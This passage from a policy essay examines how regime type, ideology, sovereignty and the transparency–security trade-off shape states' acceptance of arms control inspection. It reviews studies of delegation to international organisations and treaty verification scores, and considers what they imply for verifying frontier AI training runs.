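# Regime type, ideology and sovereignty in states' acceptance of international inspection, and what they imply for verifying frontier AI training

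## What a state accepts when it accepts inspection

In an international inspection, a state lets officials from another state or an international body visit sites it would otherwise keep closed, so that they can check whether it is complying with an agreement. Most experience with inspection comes from arms control treaties on nuclear missiles, nuclear fuel, chemical weapons and conventional armies. Researchers now ask whether something similar could work for frontier AI training, the computing runs that produce the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialised chips. The answer depends partly on technology and partly on the political question of why some governments let inspectors into their most sensitive sites and others do not.

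The record is puzzling even within a single country. Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let the superpowers fly over each other's territory. Florini's *End of Secrecy* (1998) traces the refusal to a fear that the United States would use the flights to pinpoint targets. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for decades, then signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 after political change at home. Under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

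The United States has also been inconsistent. In the 1920s Secretary of State Frank Kellogg declared that the country would not accept disarmament inspections by foreign agencies or individuals. Florini notes that by the 1990s it was prepared to go to war to enforce inspections in Iraq. It also promoted the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which allows short-notice inspections anywhere on a member's territory, but then attached conditions that limit inspections on its own soil.

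Neither the American nor the Soviet history fits very well with the common expectation that democracies accept intrusive inspection and autocracies refuse it, since the United States was a democracy throughout and the Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it opened Votkinsk. Earlier statistical studies of how states design international organisations also gave this expectation little support, according to *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025).

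### Verification and its tools

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is the gathering part. No system detects every violation, and the handbook considers verification adequate if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant one in time for the other parties to act. How much access this takes depends on the weapon and on how far the parties already trust each other. Enemies want the most verification but are also the most anxious to keep each other out.

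A state can do a good deal of monitoring without the other state's cooperation, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which are known as national technical means. The United States and Russia have collected most of the information they need about each other's forces this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm that information. Some measures fall between unilateral monitoring and on-site inspection. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), for example, obliged each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count the missiles.

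Intrusiveness is the amount of access that verification gives inspectors to places, people, records and equipment that the inspected state would otherwise keep closed. Intrusive inspection can harm even a government that means to comply, because inspectors at a military base may see weapons that the treaty does not cover, and inspectors at a chemical factory may see commercial processes. Arms control is usually reciprocal, so a government that wants to inspect others closely has to accept equally close inspection itself. Negotiators therefore weigh the checks they would like to impose against those their own government can accept.

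Routine on-site inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, and short-notice inspections come as a surprise, but neither implies suspicion. A challenge inspection also comes at short notice, but it implies an accusation because it takes place at a site that another party suspects. Treaties differ in how hard it is to block a challenge inspection. Under a "green light" rule, the inspection goes ahead only if a treaty body votes for it; under a "red light" rule, it goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it.

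These rights fall short of "anytime, anywhere" inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host of a challenge inspection learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry. The team includes no national of the accusing or accused state. If the host objects to the accuser's boundary around the site, it can propose another that encloses the whole requested area, and the two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving and take air and soil samples outside the boundary. The host must let them inside within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival at the point of entry.

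Inspectors work under managed access, agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, or ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. The Convention also allows for a state's constitutional rules on property and searches, but the state may not use them to hide a violation. So a government can withhold quite a lot and still comply fully, though there can be disputes over whether the alternative it offers is good enough.

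### Who does the inspecting

Governments care whom the inspectors work for. The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the rival superpower. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about a hundred inspectors, who are international civil servants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Many other treaty bodies do no inspections. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that most human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves.

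States that hand inspection to an international body delegate authority to it. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body. A government that delegates inspection risks an inspectorate that pursues its own agenda. States pool authority when they make decisions jointly, and if they decide by majority, a government can be outvoted. A challenge inspection can involve both delegation and pooling, because the inspectorate carries it out under delegated authority and member states may vote to start or stop it.

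Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations for 2010 on how far members had given up their vetoes and how far they had delegated authority to an independent body, and found a correlation of only 0.02 between the two. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, decides by simple majority but gives its staff little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a secretariat that drafts legislation and can take members to court, yet its members have kept their vetoes. A government's willingness to give up its veto is therefore poor evidence of its willingness to let an independent body act, and vice versa.

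*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives some idea of how states have chosen their inspectors. It sorts 99 verification mechanisms, drawn from a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, by who carries them out. The paper came out of a two-day research sprint that the centre held in April 2026, where arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students looked for lessons for AI governance. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, they do so in 53% of cases, while a body created by the treaty does the work in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

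Access also varies with the kind of inspector. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies have wider access to areas, whereas states inspecting each other tend to get deeper access to particular items. Institutional bodies also carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in the same database that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. Remote monitoring, such as by cameras and seals, is eight to nine times as common among institutional inspectors as among states inspecting each other.

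Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to the number of states involved. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but a large membership would struggle to coordinate hundreds of mutual visits, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Many of the bilateral agreements are between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure partly reflects how those two rivals deal with each other.

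### Four kinds of acceptance

People who argue over which states "accept inspection" often treat four separate acts as one: voting for a treaty, joining it, accepting its inspections without exemptions, and cooperating when inspectors arrive.

A state gives up very little by voting for verification in principle. In 1978 the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament declared that states should accept appropriate provisions for verification in disarmament agreements. The Soviet Union did not sign the INF Treaty, which allowed on-site inspections, until nine years later.

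Joining a treaty is more serious, since a state normally has to sign and then ratify it, formally consenting to its obligations. But joining shows only that the state accepts what that treaty requires. States that join the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention accept no routine inspections, because its members have never agreed on a verification protocol.

A state may also join a treaty and then narrow what inspectors can do, as the United States did with its conditions on chemical inspections. Or it can decline a voluntary agreement such as the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access to information and to sites beyond those with declared nuclear material. Managed access differs from these exemptions because every member can use it on the same terms under the treaty itself.

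Cooperation can fail even after all the legal steps are complete. UNIDIR describes how a host may be overly legalistic about a challenge inspection, or deliberately delay or obstruct it. Routine arrangements can also break down. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces to 1,550 deployed warheads each, ran until February 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that from 2023 Russia did not participate in parts of the treaty's verification regime, although it was still a party.

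These differences affect what any study of the subject can prove. Ratification counts measure joining, and UN votes measure something closer to opinion, but neither measures whether inspectors were admitted. The same state may even score high on one measure and low on another. A government that does not intend to cooperate can join readily, while one that expects its own courts and companies to hold it to the treaty's text has reason to bargain hard over exemptions.

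### Measuring intrusiveness

Another team at the Uppsala sprint tried to put a number on how demanding a treaty's inspections are. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 arms control agreements a score from 0 to 100, built from six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access that inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
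- whether inspections start automatically or on a request that the host can delay or reject
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic triggers and phase coverage each have a weight of 1.5. Independence and national technical means have lower weights, on the grounds that they are features of institutional design and do not directly verify anything.

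| Agreement | What it governs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet strategic nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian strategic nuclear forces | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
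| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score on average 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, so danger explains some of the variation in scores. It leaves much unexplained, including the low score for biological weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal capability to demand rigorous checks of each other. That explanation fits three of the top four agreements but fits the Iran deal badly, because only Iran was subject to nuclear inspections under that deal.

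The exact figures deserve caution because they came out of two days' work and depend on weights set by judgement. The team's interactive tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Giving full weight to the number of mechanisms and less to the independence of inspectors probably favours the long US–Russian treaties over multilateral ones with a standing inspectorate. The score also rates a treaty's text, not the parties' conduct, so New START's 56.84 does not reflect Russia's absence from parts of the verification after 2023.

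The widest gaps, such as the forty points between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention, would probably remain even if the scores were weighted quite differently. Inspectors entered a state that was not a liberal democracy (the Soviet Union, Russia or Iran) under each of the four highest-scoring agreements. This is partly a selection effect, because states negotiate arms control with their rivals, and the rivals of the United States have mostly been autocracies. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that autocracies always refuse intrusive inspection.

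### Competing explanations

Political scientists have proposed several explanations for these differences. Some point to regime type, meaning how a state chooses and removes its rulers. The core assumption, as Tallberg and Vikberg describe it, is that democracies are more willing than autocracies to relax state control over international organisations. Others focus on what inspectors would learn. Monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that an adversary could use against the inspected state, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. Accounts based on identity and ideology predict that a state will open up more readily to countries it regards as like itself, or to those at a small ideological distance, meaning those with similar views on how states should run international affairs. Accounts based on sovereignty emphasise the control a government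 believes it loses when an outside body gains authority inside its territory. Still others look to domestic politics and expect a closed state to admit inspectors when new leaders or coalitions take power and want something that inspection can help them get.

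## Regime type: do democracies delegate more than autocracies?

Explanations based on regime type start with what rulers must do to stay in power. An elected leader needs the votes of a broad public, while an autocrat needs the loyalty of a much smaller group, such as generals or party officials. Many researchers have inferred from this that democracies should be more willing to give international bodies real authority. They expect organisations with higher democratic density, meaning a higher average level of democracy among their members, to have stronger secretariats and courts, more majority voting, and more access for non-state actors such as campaign groups, companies and scientific experts. Tallberg and Vikberg note that the usual illustration contrasts the European Union, which has democratic members and powerful common institutions, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a largely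 autocratic grouping in which governments keep control.

If the argument held for delegated authority in general, it would give some reason to expect democracies to admit inspectors more readily.

### From staying in office to delegating authority

On this account, elected leaders look for agreements that benefit the median voter. An independent body can help by gathering information, speeding up decisions and making governments' promises more credible. An autocrat has less use for benefits spread over the whole population and more use for private rewards, such as profitable contracts, that keep the selectorate content.

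This step is weaker than it looks, because voters' gain from arms control is diffuse and few of them will connect it with an inspectorate abroad. They may respond more to the charge that foreigners are running the country's affairs. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, review research on backlash against international organisations, including evidence that criticism of these bodies sways citizens more than explanations of their benefits do. Answering to a broad public can therefore make a leader less willing to delegate.

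Tom Ginsburg argued in *Democracies and International Law* (2021) that democratic leaders, who expect to lose office eventually, want to bind their successors and can do so through an international body that the next government cannot easily control. The motive should be strongest in new democracies, whose leaders may fear a return to dictatorship. Tallberg and Vikberg add that politicians preoccupied with the next election tend to discount the long-term consequences of the institutions they design. Both ideas predict more delegation by democracies, but they are in some tension, because leaders who hardly think beyond the next election are unlikely to plan how to bind their successors.

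Autocrats are also thought to fear outside bodies because a human rights court can publicise abuses, and cooperation on environmental or social problems can give opposition activists a platform. This argument is persuasive for courts and election observers but much less so for arms inspectors, since an inspector who measures missile canisters at a factory gate has no say over elections or prisons. Autocrats may well suspect inspectors of spying, but democratic governments may too, so this fear needs a separate explanation.

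Fairley and colleagues also argue that courts, legislatures and the rule of law make a democracy's promises easier to believe, and so make other states more willing to cooperate with it. But this credibility could lead democracies to accept less inspection. Other states may ask for less access from a government whose own press and parliament would probably expose its breaches, while a closed state may have to offer access before anyone will sign an agreement with it. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether democracies should be expected to accept more inspection than autocracies or less.

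### Earlier tests

Most researchers who tested the prediction on international organisations expected it to hold, but most found little support for it. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) explain international authority mainly by the norms that members share and the range of problems they tackle together. They also tested democratic density in 76 organisations and found no relationship with delegation and only a weak one with pooling. Daugirdas and Ginsburg (2022) examined the founding treaties of about 400 organisations. Authoritarian organisations protected the independence of their secretariats in much the same way as the others and used majority decisions to a similar extent.

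Debre and Sommerer (2022) asked whether organisations lose authority when their members become less democratic. They reasoned that a government becoming more autocratic would not want an outside body watching how it ran elections. In the 15 organisations they studied, growing autocracy among the members did not coincide with less delegation, pooling or access for outsiders. In Ginsburg's own test of judicial power in 78 organisations, more democratic organisations were more likely to have provisions for resolving disputes but less likely to have set up an international court.

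Some studies do support the prediction. Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito found in *Democratic memberships in international organizations* (2016) that democratic membership was an important reason why 50 organisations gave access to non-state actors between 1950 and 2010, although Lall (2023) found no positive relationship in 52 institutions over a similar period. Bae and Moon argue in *Regime-type composition of an intergovernmental organization and dispute settlement mechanisms* (2025), using data for 1950 to 2019, that organisations with mainly authoritarian members have little incentive to create or keep strong procedures for settling disputes. Their evidence is more relevant to inspection than the evidence on access, because dispute settlement also lets an outside body judge whether a state has broken the rules. But Haftel (2013) studied 28 regional economic organisations and concluded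 that regime type was not an important influence on how far they built up their institutions.

Tallberg and Vikberg list several explanations other scholars have offered for the weak results. Autocratic organisations may copy the designs of democratic ones to look legitimate. If so, organisations with similar charters could work quite differently in practice. Reform may also be so difficult that the rules rarely change when the members' politics do. Or democratic leaders may guard sovereignty nearly as jealously as autocrats because they fear a populist reaction at home. The American conditions on chemical inspections, at least, suggest that a democracy can guard its control closely.

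### Open-ended and closed-ended cooperation

Tallberg and Vikberg's own explanation is that earlier studies mixed two types of organisation that pose very different risks to autocrats. A general-purpose organisation, such as the European Union or the African Union, has an open-ended treaty and may take up any problem its members face. Its members usually belong to one region or community. A task-specific organisation has a fixed purpose and is normally open to every state affected by the problem it addresses. Their examples include the World Health Organization and the IAEA.

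When a government delegates authority to a task-specific body, it has a fair idea of what the body will do with it. The government gives up some control for some efficiency, and autocrats have no obvious reason to weigh that exchange differently from democrats. In a general-purpose body, an independent secretariat or a majority of members may push cooperation into areas nobody foresaw. This may be annoying for a democratic government but dangerous for an autocrat, because the new area could be human rights or election standards.

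Two recent disputes illustrate the danger. In 2023 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary resisted majority voting on European Union foreign policy, which would have ended its power to block sanctions on Russia. The military rulers of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger moved to leave the Economic Community of West African States, a regional bloc that was pressing them to hold elections. These cases show that rulers may resist or leave general-purpose organisations, but two hand-picked examples cannot show that rulers fear task-specific bodies less.

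### Forty organisations over seventy years

To test the argument, Tallberg and Vikberg followed 40 organisations, 17 general-purpose and 23 task-specific, from 1950 to 2019. They measured delegation and pooling on scales from 0 to 1, and access for non-state actors on a scale from 0 to 12. For democracy, they used ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates countries from 0 to 1 on criteria including the fairness of elections and freedom of expression. An organisation's democratic density is the average of its members' ratings.

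In simplified form, their model is:

design of organisation *i* in year *t* = β × D + γ × (D × G) + controls + organisation effect + error

Here D is democratic density three years earlier, and G is 1 for a general-purpose organisation and 0 for a task-specific one. The three-year lag gives governments time to renegotiate the rules. The organisation effect (a fixed effect) controls for everything about an organisation that stays constant, such as its founding purpose or region. The model therefore compares each organisation with itself at other times, rather than comparing, say, the European Union with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The other controls are the number of members, their wealth, how unequal they are in wealth and democracy, and the general trend over time.

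The coefficient β gives the relationship in task-specific organisations, and β + γ gives it in general-purpose ones. For pooling, β is −0.142 and γ is 0.599. A rise of 0.1 in democratic density therefore goes with a rise in pooling of 0.1 × (0.599 − 0.142), or about 0.05, in general-purpose organisations. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in the table, except the figures for all organisations, which come from a version of the model without the γ term.

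| Change that goes with a 0.1 rise in democratic density | All organisations | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation (scale 0–1) | 0.01, not significant | 0.02, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Pooling (scale 0–1) | 0.02, not significant | 0.05, significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Access for non-state actors (scale 0–12) | 0.07, not significant | 0.14, significant | −0.03, not significant |

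Across all organisations, more democratic membership had no significant relationship with any of the three outcomes. In general-purpose organisations, it was associated with more pooling and more access. The pooling estimate is about as large as a move from unanimity to a supermajority in both drafting an organisation's budget and the final vote on it. The access estimate is equivalent to a new rule that admits all non-state actors to one of an organisation's five policymaking bodies and gives them a regular right to make statements.

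These effects are moderate, since a 0.1 rise in an organisation's average is a large change. In organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2019, the average rose only from about 0.45 to 0.59, even though the Cold War ended and democracy spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe in that period. The Organization of American States is the clearest example of the pattern. Many of its members became democracies in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it introduced supermajority voting to suspend members whose elected governments had been overthrown, and opened several of its bodies to outside groups. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Labour Organization, which are both task-specific, had similar increases in democracy among their members, but their levels of delegation and pooling stayed the same.

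A non-significant result can mean there is no relationship or that the data are too noisy to detect one. For delegation in task-specific organisations, the case most like an inspectorate, the data are fairly informative. The standard error of β is 0.077, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in delegation associated with a 0.1 rise in democracy runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.005. That range is consistent with a small negative relationship but almost no positive one.

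The findings on delegation in general-purpose organisations are less settled. Tallberg and Vikberg ran 62 alternative versions of their models, and in 58 of them the relationship with democracy was significantly stronger in general-purpose organisations than in task-specific ones. The results for pooling were the most robust and those for delegation the least. The estimate for delegation in general-purpose organisations turned negative when they allowed the two types of organisation to follow separate trends over time, but became positive and significant when they extended the test to 74 organisations. They suggest that a real relationship may exist but be too small or uncertain to detect in the smaller sample, which seems fair. They also acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot directly show that democracy caused any of the changes.

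### Does a sensitive subject make a difference?

This result may not apply to arms inspection, because most task-specific organisations deal with matters such as postal services, fisheries or weather forecasting, where an autocrat has little to fear. States might delegate to those that deal with security more as they do to general-purpose ones.

Tallberg and Vikberg tested this objection within the task-specific group by checking whether democratic density mattered more in organisations whose work autocracies might find intrusive. They defined intrusive work in three ways: any activity in core state powers (including defence, policing and taxation), any activity in human rights, and human rights as a core policy area. If the objection were right, democracy's relationship with delegation, pooling or access should have been more positive in the intrusive group. The difference was either negative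 or not significant under every definition.

This result is the closest the study comes to the question of inspection, and it counts against the popular expectation. The evidence is thin, however, because each comparison rests on a relatively small number of organisations, as the researchers warn. "Intrusive" here describes the subject an organisation deals with, not what its staff may do on a member's territory. NATO works on defence, for example, but that does not entitle its officials to search an ally's laboratories.

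The measure of delegation has a similar gap. It records the authority of independent bodies to set the agenda, take final decisions and settle disputes, but not a right to enter a building and take samples. An inspectorate could therefore gain much wider access to sites without any change in its delegation score. The list of organisations from which Tallberg and Vikberg drew their sample includes the IAEA but not the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which would conduct a chemical challenge inspection.

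Averages across members also hide individual choices. If one state in a 180-member organisation moved from 0.2 to 0.8 on the V-Dem scale, a huge political change, the organisation's average would rise by only about 0.003. The study could hardly detect whether that state then welcomed inspectors or expelled them. Its results concern how groups of states write common rules, and a group can adopt a rule that some of its members dislike or later evade.

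The written rules may also matter less than the unwritten ones. Research on autocratisation and regional organisations has begun to look at informal practice, including Sundström, Debre and colleagues' *Informal Institutional Design and Autocratization in Regional Organizations*. In inspections, this would include how quickly a host issues visas or how much it argues over access to each room.

With those reservations, the distinction between open-ended and closed-ended cooperation is useful for AI. An inspectorate that only compared the size of training runs with an agreed limit would resemble the IAEA, so regime type should matter little to its design. An inspectorate with a mandate over dangerous AI in general would be harder to classify. As governments used AI more in policing, the media and the armed forces, it could claim a say in all of them, and autocrats would have the same reason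 to resist it as they do general-purpose organisations.

### Joining organisations

Tests of design cannot show which states join. The case that democracies are more likely to do so has traditionally been stronger, and the longest study of the subject seems at first to confirm it. Fairley and colleagues counted every state's memberships in formal international organisations from 1816 to 2023. Over the whole period, a 0.1 rise in a country's democracy score was associated with about one more membership, even after controlling for the country's wealth, military disputes, fixed characteristics and regional trends. The average state belonged to 68 organisations in 2023.

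Repeating the analysis for every 11-year window in those two centuries showed no relationship in most windows. The relationship was strong just after the Second World War, when democratising states helped to found new organisations, and again from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, when new democracies mainly joined existing ones. It was negative for part of the 1870s and has generally been absent since about 2000.

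This pattern is awkward for the theory, because elections, courts and a free press are supposed to make a democracy cooperative at all times, not just in some periods. Fairley and colleagues attribute the change to circumstances. In the two periods when democracy was spreading fast, established democracies could build institutions that suited them, and new democracies used membership to secure their political gains. Autocracies followed later, some joining the same organisations and others creating their own.

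The research also found no clear link between democracy and leaving organisations. The United States, a democracy, has withdrawn from the World Health Organization, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, which subjected Iran, an autocracy, to inspections.

Whether a state joins is weak evidence of whether it will accept inspection. Much of the research linking democracy with cooperation also relied on data from the second half of the twentieth century, so a negotiator in 2026 should be wary of assuming that the link still holds.

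### Voting on arms control

Tobias Risse's *Democracy and State Support for Arms Control* (2025) deals more directly with weapons. The Peace Research Center Prague describes it as the first global quantitative study of how a state's level of liberal democracy relates to its support for arms control. Risse coded 1,178 United Nations General Assembly resolutions by hand, combined them with states' votes from 1994 to 2016, and recorded which states co-sponsored each resolution.

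More democratic states were more supportive of conventional arms control, whoever proposed it. Democracy had no overall relationship with support for nuclear arms control, but democracies tended to support nuclear measures sponsored by other democracies more than those sponsored by non-democracies. Risse argues that democratic institutions and norms encourage cooperation on conventional weapons, but that on nuclear weapons they produce trust mainly in other democracies.

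Alliances might explain some of the nuclear result. Many democracies are allies of the United States and rely on its nuclear weapons for protection, so they have reason to oppose disarmament proposals from states outside the alliance, whatever they think of those states' political systems. Separating the two explanations would require comparing allied and non-aligned democracies.

Threats from abroad are another possible confounder, since a threatened state may oppose arms control whether or not it holds elections. *External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024) tested this with the same resolutions and found no significant effect of interstate disputes or rivalries. Threats may not matter, or two effects may cancel out, because arms control restrains both the threatened state and its enemy. A later article, *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for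 arms control* (2025), found that rivalry with a major power is associated with less support, but only among states that are not major powers themselves. For major powers, such a rivalry increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of arms control, and their support changes little.

The nuclear finding matters more for inspection than the conventional one does. Both sides would help draft a frontier AI agreement between rivals, and Risse's results suggest that democracies look closely at who proposes a measure. But a General Assembly vote commits a state to little, and Risse measures support for arms control as a whole, so a state that likes limits on weapons but dislikes inspectors could still score high.

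### Autocracies that want strong monitors

Autocracies disagree about human rights monitors, whose work bears directly on how they rule. If they feared all outside scrutiny, they should at least agree in opposing these monitors. Šatra (2021), in *To weaken, or to strengthen international human rights organizations*, examined the positions governments took in negotiating reforms of the United Nations Human Rights Council between 2006 and 2011. Some autocracies wanted to abolish parts of the Council, while others wanted only to weaken them. Democracies varied even more. India and Indonesia mostly favoured weakening the Council, whereas Ghana and Spain supported only measures to strengthen it. Some governments changed their position from one year to the next, much faster than political systems normally change.

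One problem is that regime labels are coarse. Šatra points out that in 2006 Armenia counted as an electoral autocracy because of the quality of its elections, and India counted as a democracy, yet Armenia gave citizens' groups more room to participate. Anyone who predicts a government's attitude to monitors from its regime type therefore has to decide which feature of the regime they expect to matter.

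Some autocracies go further and support even the highest level of delegation to human rights monitors. Šatra, in *Autocracies’ Counterintuitive Delegation Preferences to International Human Rights Organizations*, proposes that they do so because they can aim the monitors at rivals. A mission to a rival state, often a democracy, embarrasses that rival and uses up the monitors' limited staff and money, which might otherwise have gone into investigating the autocracy. If so, autocracies that have directed missions at their rivals in the past should be the ones that favour strong monitoring bodies. Šatra also expects the most consolidated autocracies to delegate least, and some of them to prefer that governments report on themselves.

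The hypothesis explains behaviour that the standard argument cannot, but it may apply only partly to arms control. The Soviet Union could send inspectors to Utah only by accepting Americans at Votkinsk, and more visits to one plant did not mean fewer to the other. An autocracy in a reciprocal treaty therefore cannot deflect scrutiny in the way Šatra describes. It can still want information about a rival enough to give the rival's inspectors access in return, a motive that has little to do with regime type.

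### Compliance once a treaty is in force

Even if democracies and autocracies accepted the same inspections on paper, they might treat the inspectors differently. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, designed a survey experiment to study compliance, which they say nobody had investigated systematically. It involves 2,000 senior officials from ministries and state agencies in ten countries, some democratic and some autocratic. The officials consider hypothetical treaties that vary at random in their subject, the values they promote, how they are enforced and how well other democracies and autocracies comply with them. By comparing the answers, the researchers can estimate how much each feature affects an official's preference for compliance.

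They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller difference when a treaty is technical, respects states' autonomy, and is one that most other autocracies already comply with. These are predictions rather than findings, but they follow much the same logic as the distinction between general-purpose and task-specific organisations.

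These predictions would be difficult to apply to arms inspection, because its features point in opposite directions. Counting warheads or measuring computing power is technical work, which should make the two groups of officials' views more alike, but letting foreigners into a military base or a data centre is a serious loss of autonomy, which should make them differ more. An experiment on hypothetical treaties also measures officials' preferences, while a head of government or a general may decide a dispute over a real site.

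### A measure closer to the inspectors

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a more direct indicator than any of these. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

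By the usual indices, democracies make up much less than 73% of the world's states, so many of the 137 states that have accepted the Protocol must be autocracies. This is evidence against the idea that autocracies as a class refuse intrusive inspection, but showing that they accept it as readily as democracies do would require comparing the two groups' acceptance rates. The burden of inspection also varies. Whatever its regime type, a state with no reactors and no uranium gives up very little, while a state with a large nuclear industry opens many more buildings to inspectors. A fair test would compare democracies and autocracies with similar amounts to inspect, and then track how they responded when inspectors asked for access.

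## Fear of what inspectors will learn

The access that inspectors need to show that a state isn't cheating on an arms agreement may also make that state easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and base a general theory of arms control on it. Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though both could save money by negotiating the settlement that their weapons would otherwise have brought about. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off explains why states so often refuse to give inspectors enough access to end that fear. Two states with the same number of factories to inspect can have very different amounts to lose, depending on what else the inspectors would see there.

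### Who moves, and what monitoring reveals

The model has two players, a monitoring state and an arming state, which divide a disputed benefit worth 1 in every period. Each period runs as follows:

1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action against the other state or proposes a division of the benefit. The costly action could be an invasion, air strikes, support for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
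2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons. The investment has a cost and succeeds only some of the time.
4. Success becomes public at once. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state may still detect it, and is more likely to do so if the arming state is open to monitoring.

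Openness therefore makes cheating easier to catch. It may also make a state do worse in a conflict, because inspectors may report target locations, find weaknesses in its defences or recruit informants.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitoring state either fights or tolerates the buildup. Coe and Vaynman point out in their proofs that the arming state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its plans, since both sides know that it will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state has banned weapons.

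### A deal without inspectors

In a deal, the arming state gives up the new weapons, and the monitoring state gives it a larger share of the benefit in return. If the monitoring state detects cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement a closed deal if the monitoring state relies only on national technical means. A closed deal is possible if and only if:

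δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols mean:

- δ, the discount factor: how much a state values the next period relative to this one
- λ: the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period
- τ: the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S, the surplus: what the two states together gain from the deal by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict
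- W: what the future is worth to the arming state once it has the new weapons
- V: what the future is worth to it without a deal
- k: the cost of an attempt to arm

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered and the reward stops. The reward cannot exceed S, because the monitoring state would do better without the deal if it had to offer more than that.

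As a simplified example of the condition, suppose δ is 0.9, so that a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, over the whole future. Without a deal, the future is worth 5 to the monitoring state and 4 to the arming state, which leaves a surplus of 1. New weapons would raise the arming state's value to 7, but trying to get them reduces its payoff by 0.05 and has a 0.1 chance of success. The temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × (7 − 4) − 0.05, or 0.22. The left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the monitoring state must have at least a 0.16 chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If its satellites and spies give it only a 0.10 chance, a deal without inspectors is impossible.

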